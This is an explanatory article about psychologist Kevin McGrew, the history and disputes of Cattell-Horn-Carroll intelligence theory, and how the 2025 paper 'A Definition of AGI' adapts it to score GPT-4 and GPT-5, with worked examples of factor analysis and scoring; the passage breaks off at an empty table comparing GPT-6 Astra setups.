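# Kevin McGrew and the use of CHC intelligence theory to define and measure AGI

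## Kevin McGrew, his theory of human abilities and his commentary on testing

Kevin S. McGrew is an American educational psychologist who works in psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits through tests. He helped to build the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory classifies human cognitive abilities and underlies most of the major intelligence tests that psychologists give one person at a time. In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Hein and colleagues, 2025) used it to define and score artificial general intelligence (AGI). McGrew is one of the paper's 33 authors.

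### Career

McGrew earned a master's degree in school psychology from Moorhead State University in 1975 and a doctorate in educational psychology from the University of Minnesota in 1989, according to *Kevin McGrew, PhD*, a profile from the American Psychological Association's school psychology division (Division 16). He worked for 12 years as a school psychologist in Iowa and Minnesota, mostly assessing children in special education, and then taught applied psychology at St. Cloud State University for 10 years. He now directs the Institute for Applied Psychometrics, a company he owns. His website is a partnership between the institute and Interactive Metronome, which sells timing-based training, according to MindHub's *Meet Dr. Kevin McGrew, PHD*.

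He also has a commercial interest in the tests that his theory supports. He co-wrote the third and fourth editions of the Woodcock-Johnson, a commercial battery of cognitive and achievement tests. In his biography in *Beyond IQ*, a post on his blog IQ's Corner, McGrew (2026) lists himself as lead author of the fifth edition. He also mentions his work as an expert witness in American death penalty cases that depend on whether the defendant has an intellectual disability. The blog's sidebar refers readers to a disclosure of possible conflicts of interest from test development and consulting. Much of the evidence for CHC comes from people who took successive editions of the Woodcock-Johnson.

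### How factor analysis works

CHC theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method that infers a few underlying abilities from the correlations among many test scores. In an invented example, a thousand people take four tests, two verbal and two spatial, and their scores correlate as follows (0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one).

| | Vocabulary | General knowledge | Rotating shapes | Paper folding |
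|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | .64 | .32 | .32 |
| General knowledge | .64 | 1 | .32 | .32 |
| Rotating shapes | .32 | .32 | 1 | .64 |
| Paper folding | .32 | .32 | .64 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, so people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have found it repeatedly in real test batteries. The two verbal tests also correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a spatial test.

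To explain the table, the analyst supposes that each score depends partly on an unseen ability, called a factor, and partly on things specific to that test. A test's loading is how strongly its score depends on the factor. When two tests share only one factor, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. If both verbal tests have loadings of .8 on a verbal factor, they correlate at .8 × .8 = .64, and the same loadings on a spatial factor give the other .64. The two factors must then correlate at .5 to give the .32 between a verbal and a spatial test, since .8 × .5 × .8 = .32.

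The analyst can stop at two correlated factors or add a more general factor above both to account for their correlation of .5. If each lower factor has a loading of about .71 on the general factor, the product of the loadings is .5. This top factor is *g*, the general factor of intelligence. With only two lower factors, the analyst cannot determine from the arithmetic whether to add it. Real test batteries yield more factors, and a model with *g* then makes predictions that the data can contradict, but even a good fit does not establish what *g* is.

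### How three theories came under one name

Cattell split general ability into fluid and crystallized intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, and it peaks at around age 20. Crystallized intelligence is acquired knowledge and skill, and it keeps growing for much of adult life. By 1991, Cattell's student Horn had expanded the list to nine or ten broad abilities.

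For his 1993 book *Human Cognitive Abilities*, Carroll reanalysed 461 existing datasets from the factor-analytic literature and looked for the structure that best fitted all of them. His model has three levels, or strata. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction, the skill of finding the rule behind a set of examples. The middle level contains a handful of broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, each of which covers several narrow ones. The top level is *g*. The datasets date from 1925 to 1987. *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* lists 19 countries they come from, most of them in Europe and the English-speaking world. South Africa is the only African country on the list.

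The broad abilities on Carroll's list closely resembled those on Horn's. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, describes how the two men's work came together, partly from memory, since he worked with both for 17 to 20 years. In March 1986 Carroll and Horn met in Dallas with Richard Woodcock, the test author for whom the Woodcock-Johnson battery is named. The meeting led to a revised edition of the battery, the first individual test of cognitive ability to follow the outlines of Cattell and Horn's theory. In 1993 Carroll wrote that their theory seemed to offer the best-founded approach to the structure of abilities, and test makers took this as an independent endorsement.

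McGrew put the two lists into a single framework in 1997, as the review *Giftedness* notes, to help psychologists interpret tests. He also helped to develop "cross-battery" assessment, in which a psychologist combines tests from several publishers to cover all the main broad abilities. The shared name came in 1999, when Riverside Publishing was preparing two batteries, the Woodcock-Johnson III and the fifth Stanford-Binet, with some of the same people working on both. Woodcock persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept "Cattell-Horn-Carroll" as a common label. The three theorists never announced the merger of their theories in a journal, and McGrew compares the result to an arranged marriage. The first formal definition of the theory appeared in the technical manual of the Woodcock-Johnson III. An editorial by McGrew then spread the term among researchers and became the most cited article in the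 journal *Intelligence* for the years 2008 to 2015.

The table below lists the broad abilities that appear most often in the theory, with their usual abbreviations. Older versions of the theory treat learning efficiency and retrieval fluency as one ability, long-term storage and retrieval.

| Broad ability | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Solving unfamiliar problems | Working out the rule of a new card game by watching it |
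| Comprehension-knowledge (Gc) | Acquired knowledge and language | Explaining what "reluctant" means |
| Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Learned mathematics | Calculating a 15% discount |
| Reading and writing (Grw) | Literacy skills | Spelling a dictated sentence |
| Short-term working memory (Gwm) | Holding and handling information for seconds | Repeating a phone number backwards |
| Learning efficiency (Gl) | Storing new information for later | Recalling the names of new colleagues the next day |
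| Retrieval fluency (Gr) | Producing stored information quickly | Naming as many animals as possible in a minute |
| Visual processing (Gv) | Thinking with shapes and images | Judging whether a sofa will fit through a door |
| Auditory processing (Ga) | Telling sounds apart and combining them | Following speech in a noisy room |
| Processing speed (Gs) | Doing simple tasks fast and accurately | Crossing out every "e" on a page |
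| Reaction and decision speed (Gt) | Responding to a single event | Braking when a light turns red |

The list is open to revision. A later update has 16 broad abilities, and researchers have proposed others, including emotional intelligence. The number depends on which tests people have taken and how finely the analyst divides the results.

### The dispute over *g*

Although their theories shared a name, Horn and Carroll never agreed about *g*. Horn considered it a statistical abstraction. He accepted that the positive correlations are real but held that they do not point to any single ability or mechanism in the brain. Carroll thought that *g* probably reflects something biological that affects how quickly and efficiently a person processes information, but he was less certain than later writers have suggested. McGrew quotes him asking, after the 1993 book, whether *g* might be "merely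 a mathematical artifact". Cattell took a position between the two, rejecting a single *g* in favour of several general capacities, including fluid reasoning, memory, retrieval fluency and speed.

McGrew separates two meanings of *g* that psychologists often conflate. Psychometric *g* is the factor that accounts for the largest share of what a set of tests has in common, and any competent analyst can extract it. Theoretical *g* is the brain mechanism, so far unidentified, that would produce this factor. The plentiful evidence for psychometric *g* does not show that theoretical *g* exists.

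In May 2003, a little over a month before Carroll died, McGrew spent a week with him in Fairbanks, Alaska, and the two ran a factor analysis of 46 Woodcock-Johnson III tests, using data from 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. They found nine lower factors and a large *g*. McGrew did not complete the planned second stage until 2022. He used a bifactor model, in which every test loads directly on *g* as well as on a more specific factor. The loadings on *g* ran from .25 to .86, and 35 of the 46 were at least .50. McGrew concluded that the results favoured Carroll's model over Horn's. They also counted against a third view, associated with the Swedish psychologist Jan-Eric Gustafsson, that *g* and fluid reasoning are the same thing. In a supplementary analysis, fluid reasoning loaded .83 on *g*, lower than the .89 for comprehension-knowledge.

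McGrew wrote that he reached that conclusion by reading the results as he believed Carroll would have, and that his own views on *g* differ somewhat. Carroll was annoyed that the phrase "CHC theory" implied an agreement he had never made, and Horn had complained of the same thing within months of accepting the phrase. McGrew himself therefore proposed that psychologists speak of "CHC theories", a family of related models that share most of their broad abilities but differ over what stands above those abilities in the hierarchy.

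### Critics of the theory and McGrew's replies

For about twenty years Carroll's work met little organised criticism, but in 2019 the journal *Applied Measurement in Education* published critical articles by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom and by John Wasserman, who had been involved in the overlapping test projects at Riverside.

One objection to CHC is that the evidence for it is circular. The Woodcock-Johnson team used the theory to design their tests, gave the tests to a national sample, and then cited the structure of the scores as support for the theory. McGrew accepts that the criticism was fair in the early years but calls it "now moot", because many researchers outside the original group have since tested the theory. His best evidence is an analysis that pooled subtests from six intelligence batteries and more than 3,900 people, and supported the CHC classification of all but one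 of 66 tests. A quirk of one battery could hardly produce that result, but publishers had by then built most major batteries with CHC in mind, so the analysis answers much of the objection but not all of it.

Canivez and his collaborators question the usefulness of the broad abilities. Using bifactor models, they find that *g* accounts for most of what the tests in a battery have in common, leaving little for the broad abilities to explain. They conclude that scores for the broad abilities are too unreliable to interpret in an individual, which would make a profile of someone's strengths and weaknesses across those abilities mostly noise. They want school psychologists to rely on the overall IQ score instead.

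McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, reply that the conclusion depends on the model. In a bifactor model, *g* influences every test directly, so the broad abilities can explain only the variation that *g* does not. Other researchers, led by Timothy Keith and Matthew Reynolds, use hierarchical models, in which *g* influences the tests only through the broad abilities. They find that some broad abilities help to predict reading, writing or mathematics even after taking *g* into account. McGrew and colleagues doubt that more factor analysis would resolve the disagreement, since each side is attached to its own assumptions, and they try a method that does not include *g*.

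In a psychometric network, each test is a point, and the line between two points represents their partial correlation, which measures how closely the two tests are related after the analyst removes what they share with the other tests in the set. In the invented table above, the partial correlation is about .59 between the two verbal tests and between the two spatial tests, but only about .08 between a verbal and a spatial test, so the two groups are visible without assuming a factor.

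McGrew and colleagues applied this to 3,258 people aged 9 to 19 from the national sample for the Woodcock-Johnson IV, using 20 tests. Of the 190 possible links, 149 were above zero, but most were very weak. The team chose to interpret only links of at least .15, and 26 reached that level. The strongest links joined tests of the same broad ability, such as oral vocabulary and general information (.47). At least seven broad abilities appeared as clusters: fluid reasoning, comprehension-knowledge, visual processing, auditory processing, working memory, retrieval fluency and processing speed. Earlier analyses of similar age groups from the same national sample, by Stefan Dombrowski and others, had not found all seven. McGrew's team attributed the difference mainly to those researchers' use of *g*.

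The study also shows that a test's classification can depend heavily on which other tests are analyzed with it. Number Series, in which a person finds the missing number in a sequence, counts as a reasoning test in the Woodcock-Johnson IV. When the team added it to the network along with two mathematics tests, its links to those two were .27 and .29, while its links to the fluid reasoning tests were only .06 and .09, which suggests that it measures mathematics more than reasoning.

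The network result makes it harder to dismiss the broad abilities as leftovers, but it is much weaker evidence on whether *g* exists. The numbers in the invented table follow exactly from a model with *g* at the top, and the network still divides them into two clusters with only weak links between them. A method that removes what all the tests share will find specific groups whether or not the tests have a general cause. The team also selected its 20 tests in advance as the purest measures of each CHC ability, with two to four tests per ability, and left out two tests of learning that it considered doubtful. It had a good reason to be selective, because a network changes when important tests are missing or redundant ones are present. But the selection means that the clusters partly reflect the theory that guided it, which is a milder form of the old circularity.

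If *g* is not a cause, something else has to explain why scores on mental tests correlate, and McGrew and colleagues point to newer theories that do. According to process overlap theory, different tests draw on some of the same mental processes, such as attention and working memory. According to dynamic mutualism, abilities help one another grow during childhood, as when a larger vocabulary makes reasoning easier to learn. In both theories, *g* is like an engine's horsepower. Horsepower is a real and useful measurement, but it results from the fuel, ignition, cooling and other systems working together and is not itself a part of the engine.

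### IQ's Corner

On his blog, McGrew expresses the same scepticism about single scores to an audience of school psychologists. His post of 12 November 2026 announces an interview on the *Testing Psychologist* podcast and reproduces the programme summary, which includes the horsepower comparison and a discussion of how poorly IQ predicts an individual child's achievement. To illustrate how imprecise the prediction is, suppose that IQ and school achievement correlate at .7, and that both have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The best prediction for a child with an IQ of 80 is then an achievement score of 86. The typical error is 15 × √(1 − .7²), or nearly 11 points, so about a third of such children will score below 75 or above 97.

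McGrew would add motivation and self-belief to IQ. In *A proposed shift in education (and assessment)*, posted on IQ's Corner on 4 September 2026, he contrasts an American idea of aptitude, centred on IQ and *g*, with an older European one. The European idea, which he takes from the educational psychologist Richard Snow, treats aptitude as a combination of cognitive ability with motivation, personality and other traits that affect learning. McGrew first made the case in a 2004 paper for the US Department of Education, which by his account "never saw the light of day", and published a full version in 2022 as the Cognitive-Affective-Motivation Model of Learning. In 2023 he spoke at a Gonzaga University conference. Hahn reported in *School of Education’s Assessment Conference Focuses on Cognition* (2023) that its speakers urged psychologists to weigh all of a child's scores, rather than rely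 on one IQ figure, before diagnosing a developmental disability.

McGrew made the figure in the September post with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, but AI has no other role in the post. The blog also links to a May 2026 page titled "What is an AI Brief?", but public comment by McGrew in his own name on AGI, or on the 2025 paper, is hard to find.

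## The case for defining AGI by human cognitive abilities

AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 with the stated purpose of helping to build such systems, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind instead proposed six grades of performance, from "No AI" and "Emerging" up to "Superhuman", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* They also separated narrow systems from general ones, but did not specify which tasks a general system must be able to do.

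Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this vagueness lets people revise what AGI requires whenever a system masters something that once seemed to need human intellect, and that nobody can say how far away AGI is. They therefore propose a fixed definition, in which an AGI can match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Versatility means breadth across abilities, and proficiency means depth in each.

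Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that because humans are the only known example of general intelligence, a test for it in machines should cover the abilities that make up human intelligence, which psychologists have spent about a century working out. They chose CHC because they consider it "the most empirically validated model of human cognition". Before their paper, the psychologist Patrick Kyllonen had surveyed classifications of human ability for the OECD as a basis for assessing AI.

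That is a stronger claim than McGrew made in his 2023 history of the theory, where he called CHC the most widely recognised psychometric classification of abilities. The network study by McGrew and colleagues partly supports the stronger claim, since the seven clusters it found correspond to seven of the paper's ten domains. The other three domains are reading and writing, mathematics, and long-term memory storage. *Age and Sex Invariance of the Woodcock-Johnson IV Tests of Cognitive Abilities* does not list the first two among the seven broad abilities that intelligence tests most commonly measure, and schools usually assess them with achievement tests. Long-term memory storage could not appear in the network because the team left out the relevant tests, which it considered doubtful.

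*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, points out that CHC has another advantage as a standard. Psychologists drew up its list of abilities before the debate about chatbots began, so a developer cannot drop abilities that its system lacks, and a sceptic cannot add new ones, without openly revising the definition. This protection does not extend to the choices about how to adapt the tests to machines, how to weight them and what counts as a pass, which were made when GPT-4 and GPT-5 already existed.

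### What the definition leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skill from their definition of AGI, so an AGI needs no body. Their one test of movement involves controlling a virtual mouse. They also exclude economic value. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

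The paper distinguishes AGI from several other kinds of AI. Superintelligence would greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. "Replacement AI" would do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. "Recursive AI" could carry out AI research from start to finish without human help, and "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Some of these could arrive before AGI, so a low AGI Score is not evidence that a system is harmless or commercially unimportant.

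### The ten domains and their sources

The table lists the CHC abilities that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe in their appendices as "highly related" to each domain. Each domain is worth 10 points.

| Domain | CHC broad ability | How the points divide | Sample task |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Comprehension-knowledge (Gc), domain-specific knowledge (Gkn) | Commonsense, science, social science, history and culture, 2 each | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete |
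| Reading and writing | Reading and writing (Grw) | Letters and words 1; comprehension, writing and English usage, 3 each | Find the warranty period in a product manual |
| Mathematical ability | Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, 2 each | Solve a word problem about buying bags of pens |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Induction 4; deduction 2; theory of mind 2; planning 1; adaptation 1 | Plan a three-city trip around the available flights |
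| Working memory | Short-term working memory (Gwm) | Visual 4; textual, auditory and cross-modal, 2 each | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning efficiency (Gl) | Associative 4; meaningful 3; verbatim 3 | Recall a phone number after 48 hours' worth of other experience |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Retrieval fluency (Gr) | Fluency 6; avoiding hallucinations 4 | List uses for a pencil in one minute |
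| Visual processing | Visual processing (Gv) | Perception 4; generation 3; reasoning 2; scanning 1 | Find a path to the centre of a maze |
| Auditory processing | Auditory processing (Ga) | Speech recognition 4; voice 3; phonetic coding, rhythm and musical judgment, 1 each | Say "glint" without the "l" |
| Speed | Processing speed (Gs), reaction and decision speed (Gt) | Ten timed tasks, 1 each | Pick out the largest of four numbers |

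Four CHC broad abilities have no domain: smell (Go), touch (Gh), kinesthetic ability (Gk, awareness of the body's position and movement) and psychomotor ability (Gp, which includes manual dexterity). A fifth, psychomotor speed (Gps), is only weakly linked to the speed domain. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) count six excluded abilities. They appear to include psychomotor speed and domain-specific knowledge, although the appendices connect both to a domain.

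Leaving these abilities out discards little evidence, because researchers have studied them least. *The genetics of specific cognitive abilities*, a meta-analysis of 77 studies with 747,567 twin comparisons, found no twin data for four of them or for psychomotor speed. The framework also has no domain for emotional intelligence, a more recent candidate for the CHC list, but it includes some social skills in other domains. It places theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or intend, under on-the-spot reasoning, and recognising facial expressions under visual processing.

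The framework also contains material that does not come from CHC. Hendrycks and his co-authors name no CHC narrow ability for theory of mind, planning, adaptation, the quality of a synthesised voice, or avoiding hallucinations (false statements that a system presents as fact). Together these are worth 11 of the 100 points. They link image and video generation to the narrow ability of imagery, but acknowledge that a person usually needs tools to produce a complicated picture. They include image and video generation because they regard turning abstract ideas into new images as an important part of general intelligence today. That may be a good reason to test it, but it is not based on the century of research on human test scores.

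Some narrow abilities can affect more than one score. *Intelligence across humans and machines* places general sequential reasoning, or working step by step from given premises, under fluid reasoning in its outline of CHC. The paper's appendices link it to both the mathematics domain and deduction, so a system that is weak at it could lose points in both. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept such overlaps on the grounds that real tasks rarely use a single ability.

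### How the scoring works

The AGI Score is the sum of a system's points across the ten domains. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally because they want to reward breadth and do not know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, tests of fluid reasoning predict performance on other mental tests well, which would be a reason to give them extra weight. The same correlation may not hold for AI systems, so on-the-spot reasoning gets the same weight as auditory processing. The score does not include *g*, so Hendrycks and colleagues did not have to take a side in the dispute between Horn and Carroll. They accept that other weights would be reasonable and recommend reporting a system's whole profile with the total.

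To earn the 2 points for commonsense within general knowledge, a system must pass two benchmarks without search or other tools. It must score over 85% on PIQA, where it picks the better of two ways to do an everyday physical task, and over 80% on ETHICS Commonsense Morality, where it judges whether an action is clearly wrong. Passing only one earns no points.

The science test uses Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American secondary-school students take on university-level material. The top mark, 5, often puts a student at about the 80th percentile of test-takers or higher. The subjects are physics, chemistry and biology, and physics requires a 5 on two separate exams. A system earns 1 point for top marks in one subject and 2 points for two or more. A third subject adds no points because the aim is to test for appreciable knowledge of science, not mastery of all of it. The same scoring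 rule applies to social science, which has five subjects, and history, which has four.

Suppose a system scores 92% on PIQA but 79% on ETHICS. Biology is the only science exam in which it gets a 5. It also gets a 5 in microeconomics, macroeconomics and three of the history exams. It answers questions on current affairs, where search is allowed, but fails on popular culture.

| Part of general knowledge | Result | Points |
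|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | One of two benchmarks passed | 0 |
| Science | One subject | 1 |
| Social science | Two subjects | 2 |
| History | Three subjects | 2 |
| Culture | Current affairs only | 1 |
| Total | | 6 out of 10 |

Two more percentage points on ETHICS would raise the total from 6 to 8, while a perfect score on PIQA would not change it. These thresholds are easy to apply, but the total doesn't show how close a system came to passing or how far it exceeded the threshold.

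The scoring rules vary by domain. In an area of mathematics, a system earns 1 point for basic competence and 2 for proficiency, which in calculus includes problems with several variables. In visual perception, it earns 2 points for proficiency at one of five tasks and 4 only if it is proficient at all five. Speed tests count any time the system spends "thinking". Tests of long-term memory storage must take place in a new session, without external tools, so that a system cannot pass by rereading the earlier conversation.

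Many of the tests are existing AI benchmarks, although the paper describes its method as adapting human test batteries. Others come from psychology, such as the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person is told only whether each choice is "right" or "wrong" and must work out the hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. For induction, the team uses two private sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern. Keeping the sets private makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but prevents outsiders from repeating that part of the assessment exactly.

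Hendrycks and his co-authors usually treat a benchmark as necessary but not sufficient. A system that falls short loses the points, but one that passes may still be unable to do the task in general, because it may have been trained on similar questions. They advise evaluators to check for this by rewording questions or using different ones. In the appendices, however, they call some results sufficient, including top AP marks and over 95% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, subject to checks for memorisation and robustness. They intend the definition to rest on descriptions of tasks, so that evaluators can replace an outdated benchmark with a better one.

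Some tasks have only examples and no numerical threshold, so a grader has to decide whether a synthetic voice sounds natural or a generated image fits the request. The paper invites people to estimate a system's score themselves and lets readers judge whether an estimate is reasonable. It doesn't report how closely independent graders agree, a figure that the publisher of a human intelligence test would normally provide. A difference of a point or two between systems may therefore be due to differences in grading as much as differences in ability.

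### How the AGI Score differs from an IQ score

An IQ test is norm-referenced, meaning a score shows where a person stands in a sample of people of the same age. Suppose someone answers 34 questions correctly. If people of that age average 30, with a standard deviation of 4, that score is one standard deviation above average, which is an IQ of 115. In an age group that averages 38 with the same standard deviation, the same 34 answers would give an IQ of 85.

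Combining several abilities into one IQ-style score also requires data on how those abilities correlate in people. Jolakoski and colleagues give the example of a person who is one standard deviation above average in fluid intelligence and two above in crystallized intelligence. Averaging the two scores, 115 and 130, would give 122.5. But if the two abilities correlate at .65, their sum has a standard deviation of √(2 + 2 × .65), or about 1.82. The person's total of 3 is 3 ÷ 1.82 ≈ 1.65 standard deviations above average, or a score of about 125. The combined score is higher than the simple average because fewer people do that well on both abilities together than on either one alone.

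The AGI Score does not require such a correlation, because it only adds points for passing thresholds. A system's score stays the same no matter how many others reach the same level, so a score of 57% does not mean that the system outperforms 57% of people or has an IQ of 57.

Many of the thresholds are still based on human performance. Raven's matrices, the task closest to an ordinary intelligence test, are given once as pictures and once as verbal descriptions. For each format, the grader averages the system's percentiles on the two sets of puzzles and awards no points below the 50th percentile of a human population, 1 point from the 50th up to the 90th, and 2 points from the 90th up, for a maximum of 4 points across both formats. To pass the deduction test, a system must score 86%, the human level, on a reading and logic benchmark. To match people at speech recognition, it must have a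 word error rate below 5.83% on clear recordings. Most speed tasks compare the system with the average well-educated adult.

The figures for AP exams, Raven's matrices and speech recognition come from different groups of people, and the paper reports no person's score on the full battery. The "well-educated adult" is therefore a composite, and nobody knows what a typical one would score, though it would probably be less than 100%. A person at the 70th percentile on Raven's matrices in both formats, for example, would get only 2 of the 4 points for induction. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the battery, as opposed to someone with a college degree, which is a higher standard than the wording of their definition suggests.

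The tests also assume a particular kind of education. The examples are in English, and those about culture centre on the United States. The paper acknowledges both limits and suggests adapting the tests for other languages and cultures.

### What can be traced to McGrew

McGrew is the 29th of the 33 authors and the only one whose listed affiliation is an institute for psychometrics. The reference list includes six works he wrote or co-wrote, including the network study and his 2023 history of Carroll's theory. It also includes critiques of CHC by Canivez and Youngstrom and by Wasserman.

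A diagram that presents intelligence as a processor is based on a 2018 working paper by McGrew and W. Joel Schneider, a psychologist and frequent collaborator. The diagram shows how the abilities relate to one another, while the scoring treats each domain separately. The working paper summarised an update to CHC theory that the two published the same year.

That update split long-term storage and retrieval in two, and Hendrycks and colleagues followed it by giving each half its own domain in the AGI Score. Memory beyond the short term is therefore worth 20 points. Under the older version of the theory, it could have been a single domain worth no more than any other. McGrew also lists the division of perceptual speed into searching and comparing among the recent revisions to CHC, and the AGI Score has a separate point for each.

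The paper makes little use of the Woodcock-Johnson tests. One of its visual reasoning examples, a picture that the test-taker has to identify, comes from the third edition, which McGrew co-authored. The scoring does not include the full battery.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also compare overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, as McGrew does. They credit the comparison to a 2000 article by the psychologist Arthur Jensen, so its appearance in the paper does not show that McGrew introduced it. The paper has no statement of author contributions, and its acknowledgments only thank five other people for feedback, so it is unknown whether McGrew helped choose the domains or set the thresholds.

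## What the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 show

Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, a score of 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 57%. Newer models have since overtaken both, so these scores describe AI as of autumn 2025.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 | Half of culture |
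| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 | None |
| Mathematical ability | 4 | 10 | 6 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 | Half of induction; adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 | All auditory, most visual and half of cross-modal memory |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 | Avoiding hallucinations; two of six kinds of fluency |
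| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 | Reasoning; scanning; half of perception; one kind of generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 | Phonetic coding; rhythm; musical judgment; part of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 | Seven of ten timed tasks |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 30 | 43 points |

Hendrycks and his co-authors call this profile "jagged". GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, including competition algebra and multivariable calculus, but none for storing new memories, which most adults do without effort. It scored best in domains where a model can draw on a vast amount of training data.

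An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%, and one passage of the current version still does. The 58% was probably an addition error. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, used that figure and reprinted the sub-scores behind it, which are identical to the current ones and add up to 57. His totals for nine of the domains also match the current table, so the extra point was most likely in the working memory total.

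### Where the 30 points came from

Twelve of the 30 points depend on GPT-5's ability to handle images and sound: 4 in visual processing, 6 in auditory processing and 2 gained in working memory. GPT-4 scored zero in visual and auditory processing because the version the team scored could not take images or sound as input.

The 4-point gain in reading and writing came from fixing more specific faults. GPT-4 processed text in chunks called tokens, which are often longer than a letter, so it had trouble with questions about the letters in a word. It could also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so it read and proofread long documents badly. GPT-5 largely overcame both problems.

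The reasoning score rose the most, from 0 to 7. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, attribute the gain to models that work through a problem at length before answering. Adam Khoja is one of the 33 authors of the definition, and Laura Hiscott is a writer at the magazine AI Frontiers. They suspect that weak vision explains much of GPT-5's remaining shortfall in reasoning. On Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles in the induction test, leading models did worse than most people when given pictures. When given descriptions in words, they scored 15 to 40 points higher and did better than most people. GPT-5's 2 points out of 4 for induction probably came from the verbal half. In another test, an engineer enlarged the puzzles of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, without changing their logic, and the models' performance dropped sharply. If Khoja and Hiscott are right, a single weakness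 in perception lowered GPT-5's scores in vision, reasoning and working memory.

Because of the pass marks, the scores also don't show how close GPT-5 came to passing. It got no points for visual reasoning, which requires more than 80% on each of five benchmarks. On part of one of them, SPACE, it scored 70.8%, compared with 43.8% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and an average of 88.9% for people. The perception score includes a test of whether the events in a video are physically possible, on which the best models of the time did only slightly better than chance. Ordinary progress would probably close the gap on SPACE much sooner than the gap on the video test.

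Both models lost 4 points because of hallucinations. To earn these points, a system must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, without searching the internet. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30%. Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less often, which Khoja and Hiscott take as evidence that the problem is tractable.

### Why memory storage stayed at zero

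A language model learns during training, when its developer adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the model works from its context window, the text and other input it can take in at one time. Each new session starts with an empty window, so GPT-5 could repeat a phone number from earlier in the same conversation but not from a previous one.

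The tests in Appendix F of the definition paper target this gap. The tester presents some material, gives the system 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience, and then asks about the material in a new session with external tools switched off. The tasks include answering questions about the plot of a 3,000-word story, matching a voice to a name, encrypting a message with a cipher learned earlier, and continuing to use the Oxford comma without a reminder. A model with fixed weights and an empty context window has nowhere to store the material, so it will score zero however capable it is in other ways.

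The result depends partly on what counts as the system. A chatbot product might write notes on each conversation and insert them into the next one. The appendix gives internet search as its example of an external tool and does not mention such notes. If the notes counted as part of the system, the system could plausibly pass the tests of recalling a short text, following a user's preferences and carrying out a procedure it had been taught, which are worth 1 point each. It would have more trouble with faces, voices and films, which are hard to put into notes, and with any detail the notes left out. By this rough estimate, counting the notes would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 60%, and the other 7 missing points would still reflect a real limitation of the model.

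Hendrycks and colleagues would probably object even to those 3 points. They use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a strength in one area compensates for a weakness in another, and they describe two. The first is to load everything a system might need, such as all the code for a software project, into a very long context window. They consider this expensive and inefficient, and they expect it to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. The second is to have the model look facts up through search, which hides both its unreliable recall of what it learned in training and its lack of any memory for its own experience. They instead envision something like a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model gains experience.

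The rule against tools is reasonable for a test of memory, since a psychologist would not let a person take notes during one either. But later models cast some doubt on the prediction that workarounds fail on long tasks. According to Huxiu's Chinese commentary *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can work on complex tasks for days without help. However, it is much less dependable on long tasks than on short ones. The longest tasks it can handle alone are 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only 70 minutes at 80%.

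A test of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a model's performance can depend on the software around it. In this benchmark, a system explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal of each without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the other, the software also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

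| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
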